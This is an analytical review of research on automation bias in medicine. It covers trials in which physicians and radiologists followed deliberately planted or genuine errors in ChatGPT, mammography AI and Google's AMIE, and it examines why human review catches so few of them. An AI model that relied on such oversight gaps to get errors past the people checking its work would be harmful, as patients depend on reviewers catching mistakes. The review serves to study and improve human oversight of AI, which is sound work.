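*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial of whether physicians defer to ChatGPT when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

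Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians could ignore the AI, and about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

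Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These are averages over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, wrong advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points and first-choice accuracy by about 37 points on the cases with errors. The true effect could be somewhat smaller, because physicians who noticed an error may also have stopped trusting the correct advice.

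The trial had no group working without ChatGPT. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes one earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning and another in which it brought a modest improvement. The benefit may be greater for physicians with AI training, which everyone in Qazi's trial had. The wrong advice may therefore have left them less than 14 points below their unaided level.

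### Does experience protect readers?

A 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues remains the usual reference for the size of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review, describes it as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a newly developed AI had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

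*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a similar study of aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm, and the researchers counted how often readers still rated those scans as unremarkable.

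| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but by different amounts. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced mammogram readers almost in half. Very experienced readers of brain scans were apparently unaffected, but each brain-scan percentage is based on only 30 readings, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

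The kind of error may explain part of the difference. A false mark on a scan shows the reader where to look, and an expert who knows the harmless variations of blood vessels can dismiss it. A wrong BI-RADS category gives the reader nothing specific to check. The 80 cancers that the AI missed in the breast screening example would be harder still to check for, because the AI would have left no mark on them.

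*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes chest X-ray experiments in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to wrong answers on hard cases, a harm that average accuracy alone would not have revealed.

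Less experienced clinicians also tend to gain more from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not specialists. Much of the improvement disappeared when the model's answers were biased. Restricting review to senior clinicians would therefore reduce the harm from wrong outputs, but senior clinicians are scarce and may gain little from correct outputs.

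### When a physician signs off the AI's work

In these experiments the AI advised a clinician who was making a diagnosis. Google tested an arrangement closer to review, in which the AI does most of the consultation and a physician approves its work later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the company's medical chatbot AMIE that interviews patients by text and is instructed not to give them individual medical advice. It then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The overseeing physician reads the note, can check it against the transcript, makes edits, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

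Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios with known answers. The same actors also consulted a group of early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, both working under the same restriction. Twenty physicians with more experience oversaw the cases without knowing whether the AI or a person had conducted the interview.

Nobody planted errors, so the study doesn't provide a catch rate. But independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing, which gives an idea of what the oversight added. The overseers approved the AI's message in 93.3% of scenarios, sometimes after edits. Their edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios (6.7%) and made them worse in 13 (21.7%).

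The overseers improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses more often than the AI's, in 20% of scenarios. The AI's diagnoses were better to begin with, which left less to correct, but an automated rater still found its leading diagnosis wrong in about 18% of scenarios. The independent physicians rated the overseers' decisions favourably in only half of the AI's cases, and they usually complained that the overseer had not edited the notes appropriately.

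Overseeing the AI took physicians about 40% less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. Vedadi and colleagues caution that their set-up does not reproduce existing clinical practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The overseers were using an unfamiliar tool and could not examine anyone. Even so, their changes to the diagnoses seem to have contributed little to the good results they and the AI achieved together.

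### Remedies

The most direct test of a remedy is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Qazi's team randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who again diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, this time version 5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a red, orange or green light for each case. The researchers calculated each score by averaging the scores from three language models from different families.

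The group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The physicians received the light and the benchmark figure together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

The planted errors may also have made the remedy look more effective than it would be with real ones. The researchers inserted these mistakes themselves, so there was no particular reason to expect three other language models to make them too. Models are more likely to share real mistakes, since the comparison of 2,133 written cases described earlier found that language models' errors tend to resemble one another more than they resemble physicians' errors. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will wrongly be green.

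Another common proposal is to have the AI explain its reasoning, so that clinicians might notice where it goes wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomised 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis.

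Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The plain diagnosis added 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) and the ranked list 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0), but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors.

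The study's data on wrong answers give this conclusion little support. The errors were GPT-4's own, which makes them more realistic than planted ones. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists' answers matched the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain answer, so the reasoning gave almost no extra protection. The step-by-step version was right in 80% of cases and the plain version in 75%. This difference could explain some of the step-by-step version's advantage, although the advantage persisted after the researchers adjusted for correctness.

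The ranked list did much worse. Radiologists followed its wrong first choice 80% of the time when the explanation was also wrong and 63.3% of the time when it was right. Perhaps a list of alternatives makes it look as if someone has already weighed them. All of these percentages come from only a few cases, since each version was wrong on four to seven of the 20.

Explanations had similarly modest effects in other studies. In the study of rare blood diseases, additional reasoning from the model did not undo the harm from biased answers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an image that highlighted what had influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

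Whether clinicians form an opinion first seems to matter more. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to the AI's recommendation if they saw it before making their own judgment. The researchers expected this of laypeople but also saw it among physicians, who deferred particularly strongly when they first saw a language model's explanation. An explanation may therefore help clinicians who already have an opinion to test it, but discourage others from forming their own.

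Making a judgment before seeing the AI's output uses up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. A radiologist can record an opinion on a mammogram before seeing the AI's, as in ordinary double reading. But a physician who wrote a full reply to each patient before opening the AI's draft would no longer need the draft. A service might instead ask the physician to write something shorter first, such as the most worrying possibility in the patient's message.

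All of Qazi's physicians had taken the 20-hour course, so training did not make them immune to AI errors. It may still have helped, but only a comparison with untrained physicians would show that. The chest X-ray experiments suggest that a general warning about reliability is not enough either. Such a warning applies equally to every output, so it doesn't help clinicians decide which ones to doubt.

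A forced pause, which makes the reviewer wait before accepting an output, would guard against hasty approval, but none of the experiments described here tested one on its own. Time alone may not be enough. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the wrong advice still lowered their scores.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. This is called the prevalence effect. It may be because people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see, or because they stop searching sooner.

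The first explanation can be put in numbers. Suppose a reviewer gives each AI output a suspicion score and queries any output that scores above some threshold. Scores for correct outputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for wrong outputs follow the same curve but with a mean of 2.

With a threshold of 1.5, the reviewer catches 69% of the wrong outputs and needlessly queries 6.7% of the correct ones. That would mean about one needless query for every three errors caught in Biro's set of messages, where 22% of the drafts were wrong, but about 48 for every error caught in a service where 0.2% of outputs are wrong.

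Few busy clinicians would tolerate that for long. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would reduce the needless queries to about ten for each error caught, but the catch rate would fall to 31%, even though the reviewer would be just as good at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in a service worth running. ChatGPT's advice was wrong in half the cases that one of Qazi's groups saw, and the suggested rating was wrong for 12 of Dratsch's last 40 mammograms. Even the 22% error rate in Biro's study is more than 100 times the 0.2% in the calculations above. Experiments use high error rates because lower ones would require too many cases. At 0.2%, a researcher would need to give each reviewer 5,000 cases to show them ten wrong outputs.

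Disease prevalence is a related problem. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) examined how radiologists respond to AI and to a high prevalence of cancer. They used old Swedish screening mammograms, half from women with cancer. The original screening assessments of the same images allow a comparison between routine reading, where cancer is rare, and a laboratory session where it is common. A similar test for AI errors would place the same wrong outputs in two sets of cases, one where the AI was often wrong and one where it was almost never wrong.

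The prevalence effect also means that a better AI could be harder to supervise. Suppose a new version halves the number of serious errors from 200 to 100, and clinicians review every case. If their catch rate fell from 60% to 20% because errors had become so rare, they would miss 80 errors, the same number as before. The size of that drop is hypothetical, but a service that upgrades its AI can't assume that its old catch rate still applies.

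Catch rates are probably lower in practice for other reasons too. People who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual. A session with six or 18 cases is also weak evidence of how attentive a reviewer will be after months of accepting outputs that were nearly all correct.

### Why real catch rates could be higher

The experiments could also make clinicians look worse at catching errors than they are. Participants deal with patients who don't exist or whom they will never meet. In practice, a physician may know the patient and can spot a misspelled medicine by checking the prescriptions in the medical record. A physician who is responsible for what happens next also has more reason to check.

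Researchers choose the planted errors, and they may choose ones that are more convincing than those an AI would produce. Dratsch's radiologists believed they were using a new AI product, and ten correct suggestions in a row had given them reason to trust it. A radiologist who has used a real product for a year may have learned what kinds of mistakes it makes. All the samples were also small, with nine readers in the aneurysm study and 44 physicians in Qazi's first trial.

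Some evidence suggests that clinicians are less deferential to AI in live services. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot called PreA prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. If the physicians had simply copied PreA's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of physicians without it. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

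This is weaker evidence of independence than it appears. If the chatbot and the physicians usually reached the same conclusions, their notes would look alike whether or not anyone copied. The comparison also can't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the AI's drafts, and that nearly all the drafts they did use needed editing before sending. In Biro's simulation, by contrast, more than a third of the physicians sent each wrong draft unedited. Clinicians who ignore a draft can't pass on its errors, but some of Biro's physicians edited a draft without correcting the mistake in it. The amount of editing in the live pilots therefore doesn't show how many drafts reached patients with errors still in them.

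## A randomised trial of AI that decides which mammograms get two readers

MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, randomised more than 100,000 women attending ordinary screening and followed them for two years to see which cancers the readers had missed. That brings it closer to showing how many patients a live service would harm, which experiments with planted errors can't do.

### How the score set the number of readers

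Women had mammograms at four sites in southwest Sweden, and radiologists at one unit in Malmö read them all. In the AI group, Transpara, a program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, first scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

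Readers in the AI group could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers were supposed to turn these marks on only after reading the image without them. When two radiologists read an examination, the second could see the first's assessment, as is normal in the region. The software gave a special flag to roughly the top 1% of examinations, and readers had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In both groups, a reader could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, a form of arbitration in which two radiologists decide together.

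Lång and colleagues broke down the first 39,996 women in the AI group by score:

| AI score | Share of examinations | Readers | AI marks | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | One | No | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 16% | One | Yes | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 7% | Two | Yes | 208 | 14 |

The software failed to score the remaining 0.8%, which received ordinary double reading.

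Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In the table, 85% of the cancers found were in the 7% of examinations that scored 10. Triage can therefore save a lot of work by dropping the second reader from the other examinations, and should miss few of these extra cancers.

The researchers also wanted the score to influence the readers. They expected radiologists who saw a high score to suspect cancer more quickly and so miss fewer cancers, and those who saw a low score to raise fewer false alarms. This deliberately uses the prevalence effect, but it may also make a reader slower to suspect a cancer that the AI has wrongly scored low.

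### The comparison

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening and 172 opted out. The hospital's image system randomly assigned the other 105,934 after their images were taken. The researchers then excluded 19 women, which left 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group.

The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. This makes it unlikely that one group had better readers, although only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone in the AI group.

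The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Lång and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the AI group would pass only if the trial could rule out a larger increase. They say they chose this margin by considering interval cancers together with the reading workload. In effect, they would have accepted somewhat more missed cancers in return for much less reading.

They also checked safety after about 80,000 women had joined. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the programme's usual 5. The AI group's rate was 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group.

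### The results

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the main outcome. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

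| Measure | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |
| Recall rate | 2.1% (2.0–2.2) | 1.9% (1.8–2.1) |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

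Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 in the control group, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They did 44% less reading. They recalled 83 more women but had only seven more false alarms.

Reducing the number of readings did not lead to more consensus meetings, which both groups held for just under 4% of examinations. But in the London study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrations rose sharply when AI replaced the second reader. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved in MASAI, so they estimated it from the number of readings. Assuming 50 examinations an hour, they calculated that AI had saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work by the time of the safety check.

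### Why non-inferior does not mean fewer interval cancers

The AI group had 82 interval cancers, 12% fewer than the 93 in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The AI group passed because the upper end is below the 20% margin. But the interval also includes a ratio of 1, and if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

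The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. For a service screening 100,000 women, the best estimate is therefore 21 fewer interval cancers, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 70 fewer to 28 more.

The AI group narrowly passed the trial's main test. It had 82 interval cancers, against 93 in the control group, and needed 83 or fewer to pass. With 84, a standard calculation that reproduces the published confidence interval gives an upper limit of 1.21, high enough to fail. The test was hard to pass for a trial of this size, since even equal numbers of interval cancers in the two groups would have been inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% fall in interval cancers, the trial would have needed well over a million women.

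News coverage often left out this uncertainty. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces text from *The Lancet*, presents the 12% fall as an established effect. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval*, Hall (2026) even calls the decreases significant.

The difference in aggressive interval cancers is also uncertain. The AI group had 43 cancers of subtypes other than luminal A, which tends to have a better prognosis, and the control group had 59. Gommers and colleagues only describe this difference. A simple calculation from the two counts gives a ratio of 0.73, with a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 1.08, which again includes 1, meaning no difference.

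Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031), but this doesn't prove that the AI group had fewer missed cancers. Sensitivity here is the percentage of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening (338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without). Finding more cancers at screening raises this percentage even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about 70% of the improvement comes from the additional detections alone.

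### What readers did with the AI's mistakes

MASAI measured the combined error rate of radiologists and AI, but not the catch rate, and nobody planted errors. A good overall result could come from readers who corrected many of the AI's mistakes, or from an AI that made few.

Readers often rejected the AI's alarms, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women in the extra-high-risk group despite the instruction to recall them unless the alarm was obviously false. Lång and colleagues inferred from the unchanged false-positive rate in their safety analysis that automation bias had done no harm. But that rate reflects only the harm from accepting false alarms. Readers may also have wrongly rejected some correct alarms, as the human pairs did in London, or trusted a low score on an image that showed cancer.

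Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, single readers also found 36 cancers in examinations with low scores (1 to 9), including six in examinations that scored 1 to 7 and had no marks. Some of these women may have mentioned a lump, because about a quarter of the recalls at these scores were for symptoms the women reported. To calculate a catch rate, the researchers would also need to know how many cancers the readers missed at these scores.

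These six cancers also give a rough idea of what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring images. The service would save more than 30,000 readings in this group and miss at least six of the 244 cancers found, or 2.5%. MASAI did not test this. In the *Lancet* text that ecancer reproduces, Gommers says the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

The trial also cannot show which part of the design produced the benefit, because the AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the visible scores and the marks. Hernström and colleagues compare their 29% gain in detection with two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to one reader's work increased detection by only 4–5% over double reading. In the Swedish study, radiologists saw the AI's information only at the consensus meeting. Hernström and colleagues suggest that giving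 readers this information during the first read may explain part of MASAI's larger gain, although the software was also different.

Lång's team is now studying the readers' behaviour more directly. She told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (the headline gets the result backwards), that they are running the same AI on the control group's images. This will let them compare how radiologists read images with similar scores with and without the AI's output. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to find out which were visible on the original mammograms.

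Readers' behaviour may also change over time. The gain in detection was 20% at the safety check and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to use the AI and come to trust it more. Subtracting the safety-check figures from the full-trial figures gives about 7.2 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 4.6 without among the last 26,000 women, although chance and late-confirmed diagnoses could explain much of this. More trust helps when the AI is right, but Lång and colleagues warn that it could turn into over-reliance.

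### Overdiagnosis, experienced readers and newer software

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, which exposes a woman to treatment she didn't need. It is a reasonable worry in MASAI because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later, for example at the next screen, or never.

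Lång and colleagues raised the issue of overdiagnosis in 2023 because the AI group had more in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the place where they began. In the full trial there were 68 with AI and 45 without. Hernström and colleagues reply that the lowest-grade cases of the main type, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase, with three in each group. Twelve of the additional cases were high grade, and nine were intermediate grade and could add to overdiagnosis.

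This answers the concern about in situ cancers fairly well, but not the concern about invasive ones. The largest increase by grade was in grade I invasive cancers, which look least aggressive under the microscope. The AI group had 100 and the control group had 67, which accounts for 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers. But the AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group, and finding those early is likely to help. The next screening round should help to separate the two explanations, because fewer advanced cancers should appear later if AI mostly finds dangerous cancers sooner. Lång told Allegretto that her team plans to study this.

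Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, praised the trial's size and design in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), but warned that the results may not apply to less experienced radiologists, other software or other populations. Fourteen of the trial's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Lång and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect services will have to revise the qualifications for reading alone with AI. The planted-error experiments suggest that these qualifications should be strict, since wrong AI output misled inexperienced readers most.

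The trial is also limited by having tested only version 1.7.0 of Transpara, on images from one make of mammography machine. Some later versions may differ little. The German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used version 1.7.3, which the manufacturer says has the same algorithm. For larger changes, Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms, run updated software on them and check its accuracy against the known outcomes. This is a sensible way to test the AI's own error rate, but it can't show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores.

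A score of 10 may also not mean the same thing everywhere. ScreenPoint Medical had calibrated Transpara to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but in the safety analysis 21% scored 1 and only 7% scored 10. A different distribution would change how much reading a service saves and what share of cancers it leaves to a single reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's mammography AI. When researchers deployed it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating.

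### Other randomised trials

MASAI published its final results in January 2026. According to Allegretto, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any by then. Other large studies, such as the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, did not assign women at random. Two larger randomised trials should fill some of the gaps.

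The British trial EDITH will involve about 30 screening centres. It was registered in November 2025, and its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), lists it as recruiting. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reports that it will test five AI platforms, so it could show whether MASAI's results depend on one product. Because screens are three years apart, a full count of interval cancers will not be available before late 2028, even for the first participants.

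In the United States, the PRISM trial is meant to include about 400,000 mammograms over two years at six medical centres, according to UCLA Health. Most will be three-dimensional images, which MASAI did not use. A computer will randomly assign each mammogram to be read with or without AI support, and each centre will otherwise work as usual. PRISM will therefore test whether AI helps American radiologists, but not whether a service can safely go from two readers to one. It also uses Transpara, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence in breast*, so its results will show little about other companies' products.

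## When AI and reader disagree: who is right and who decides

In the MASAI trial, radiologists could see the AI's score before they read an image, so the trial can't show which cancers they would have found without it. A paired design can show this because the AI and the radiologists judge the same images without seeing each other's verdicts. Researchers then follow up the cases where the two disagree. Both judge the same women, so neither can have more cancers to find by chance.

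### What each kind of case needs

With one AI and one reader, every image belongs in one of four cells. The table includes the 640 easy-to-see and 160 hard-to-see cancers from the earlier example.

| Who flags the image | Cancers in the example | What usually happens next | What the service must learn before it can state an error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | Recall, or arbitration at some centres | Test results for recalled women, and follow-up of any the panel dismissed |
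| Only the AI | 120 | Arbitration | Test results for recalled women, and follow-up of those the panel dismissed |
| Only the reader | 40 | Arbitration | Test results for recalled women, and follow-up of those the panel dismissed |
| Neither | 40 | An all-clear letter | Follow-up through the next screen, or a thorough examination of a random sample |

Tests quickly show whether most of the recalled patients have cancer. The 40 cancers that neither the AI nor the reader flagged can take years to appear, and until then the service knows of at most 760 cancers. It would calculate the AI's sensitivity as 95% (720 of 760) when the true figure is 90% (720 of 800).

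A paired study can still compare the AI with the reader straight away. If N is the true number of cancers, the ratio of their sensitivities is:

(720 / N) ÷ (640 / N) = 720 / 640 = 1.125

N cancels out, so the AI finds 12.5% more cancers than the reader however many both missed. But this holds only if every woman with a flagged cancer has follow-up tests. If an arbitration panel dismissed 60 of the 120 cancers that only the AI flagged and recalled all the other women with flagged cancers, the ratio would fall to 660/640, or 1.03. The AI would then look about equal to the reader despite being clearly better.

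Many evaluations examine only the cases that the AI or the human readers flagged. In *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) describe eight months in South Birmingham when an AI silently read mammograms alongside the usual two readers. The team reviewed the images that the AI and the readers both flagged and those on which they disagreed, but not those that both cleared.

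### Two radiologists and an AI in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a paired-design study of 55,581 women screened at a Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and Lunit's AI program Insight MMG read each woman's mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists met to decide whether to recall her. They could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked.

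Because every flag went to the panel, the researchers could work out afterwards what each combination of readers would have found.

| Who read the images | Readings by radiologists | Panel discussions | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | About 111,000 | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | About 55,600 | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 0 | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
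| Two radiologists and AI | About 111,000 | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

In a study by Dembrower and colleagues, partly funded by Lunit, replacing one of two radiologists with AI led to 11 more cancer diagnoses, an increase of 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). The researchers had been willing to accept finding up to 15% fewer cancers. There were also 73 fewer recalls, and radiologists did half as many readings. The panel had 868 more cases to discuss, but even if a discussion takes five times as long as a reading, this would use only about 8% of the time saved.

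Two radiologists with AI found 19 more cancers than two radiologists alone, but with 87 more recalls and 1,898 more discussions. Because the AI did not replace either radiologist, it did not reduce their reading.

Of the 269 cancers, the AI and at least one radiologist both flagged 227, only radiologists flagged 23, and the AI alone flagged 19, marking the right place in each. The study couldn't measure absolute sensitivity, because nobody yet knew how many cancers all three readers had missed or the panel had dismissed. Unlike MASAI, it also couldn't compare interval cancers between the strategies, because every woman went through the same triple reading.

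AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. But the panel decided whom to recall knowing what two radiologists had thought of each image. If only the AI read the images first, the panel would lack that information and might recall more healthy women or dismiss more cancers.

### The panel trusted radiologists more than the AI

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, later examined how the panel's decisions depended on who had raised the flag. The next table gives the results, which cover 54,991 of the women.

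| Who flagged the image | Images discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28 |

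The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a single radiologist as one flagged only by the AI, yet the AI's flags led to more cancers being found. Among the women recalled after only the AI flagged them, 22% had cancer. But the panel presumably recalled the women whose images looked most suspicious, so the cancer rate among the other 1,800 may have been far lower. The 22% figure therefore doesn't show that the panel should have recalled many more of them.

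Cancers per flag is a fairer comparison, and if anything it is biased against the AI, because the panel sent fewer of the AI's flags for testing. On this measure, a flag from the AI alone was about twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as a flag from one radiologist alone, but these flags led to only 28 cancer diagnoses in total, so the difference could be due to chance. Chance can't explain the results for images with two flags. The panel recalled more women when two radiologists agreed than when the AI and one radiologist did, but the AI and one radiologist together found almost seven times as many cancers.

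Dembrower's team thinks the panel was more likely to dismiss the AI's flags because it knew two colleagues had found nothing suspicious. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the team also suggests that the AI may pick up signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, so a panel that saw nothing wasn't necessarily biased. The planned analysis of interval cancers should show how many of the women whose flags were dismissed had cancer.

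### Another look at images that people had cleared

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a screening provider in Hungary that used AI only to recheck mammograms that radiologists had cleared. At four sites, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, without AI. Mia, a program made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, then examined the images. If it flagged one that the radiologists had cleared, another experienced radiologist looked at it, with the suspicious areas marked, and decided whether to recall the woman.

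This arrangement leaves the radiologists' own recalls alone, so it can find more cancers without missing any they would have caught, unless the first two readers become less careful because they know there is another check. It requires some extra reading and leads to some extra recalls.

| Phase | Women | Images sent for another look | Extra recalls | Extra cancers | Images reviewed per extra cancer |
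|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021 | 9,112 | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 79 |
| Live use, July 2022 to January 2023 | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 |
| Live use with a stricter threshold (simulated) | 15,953 | 457 | 24 | 10 | 46 |

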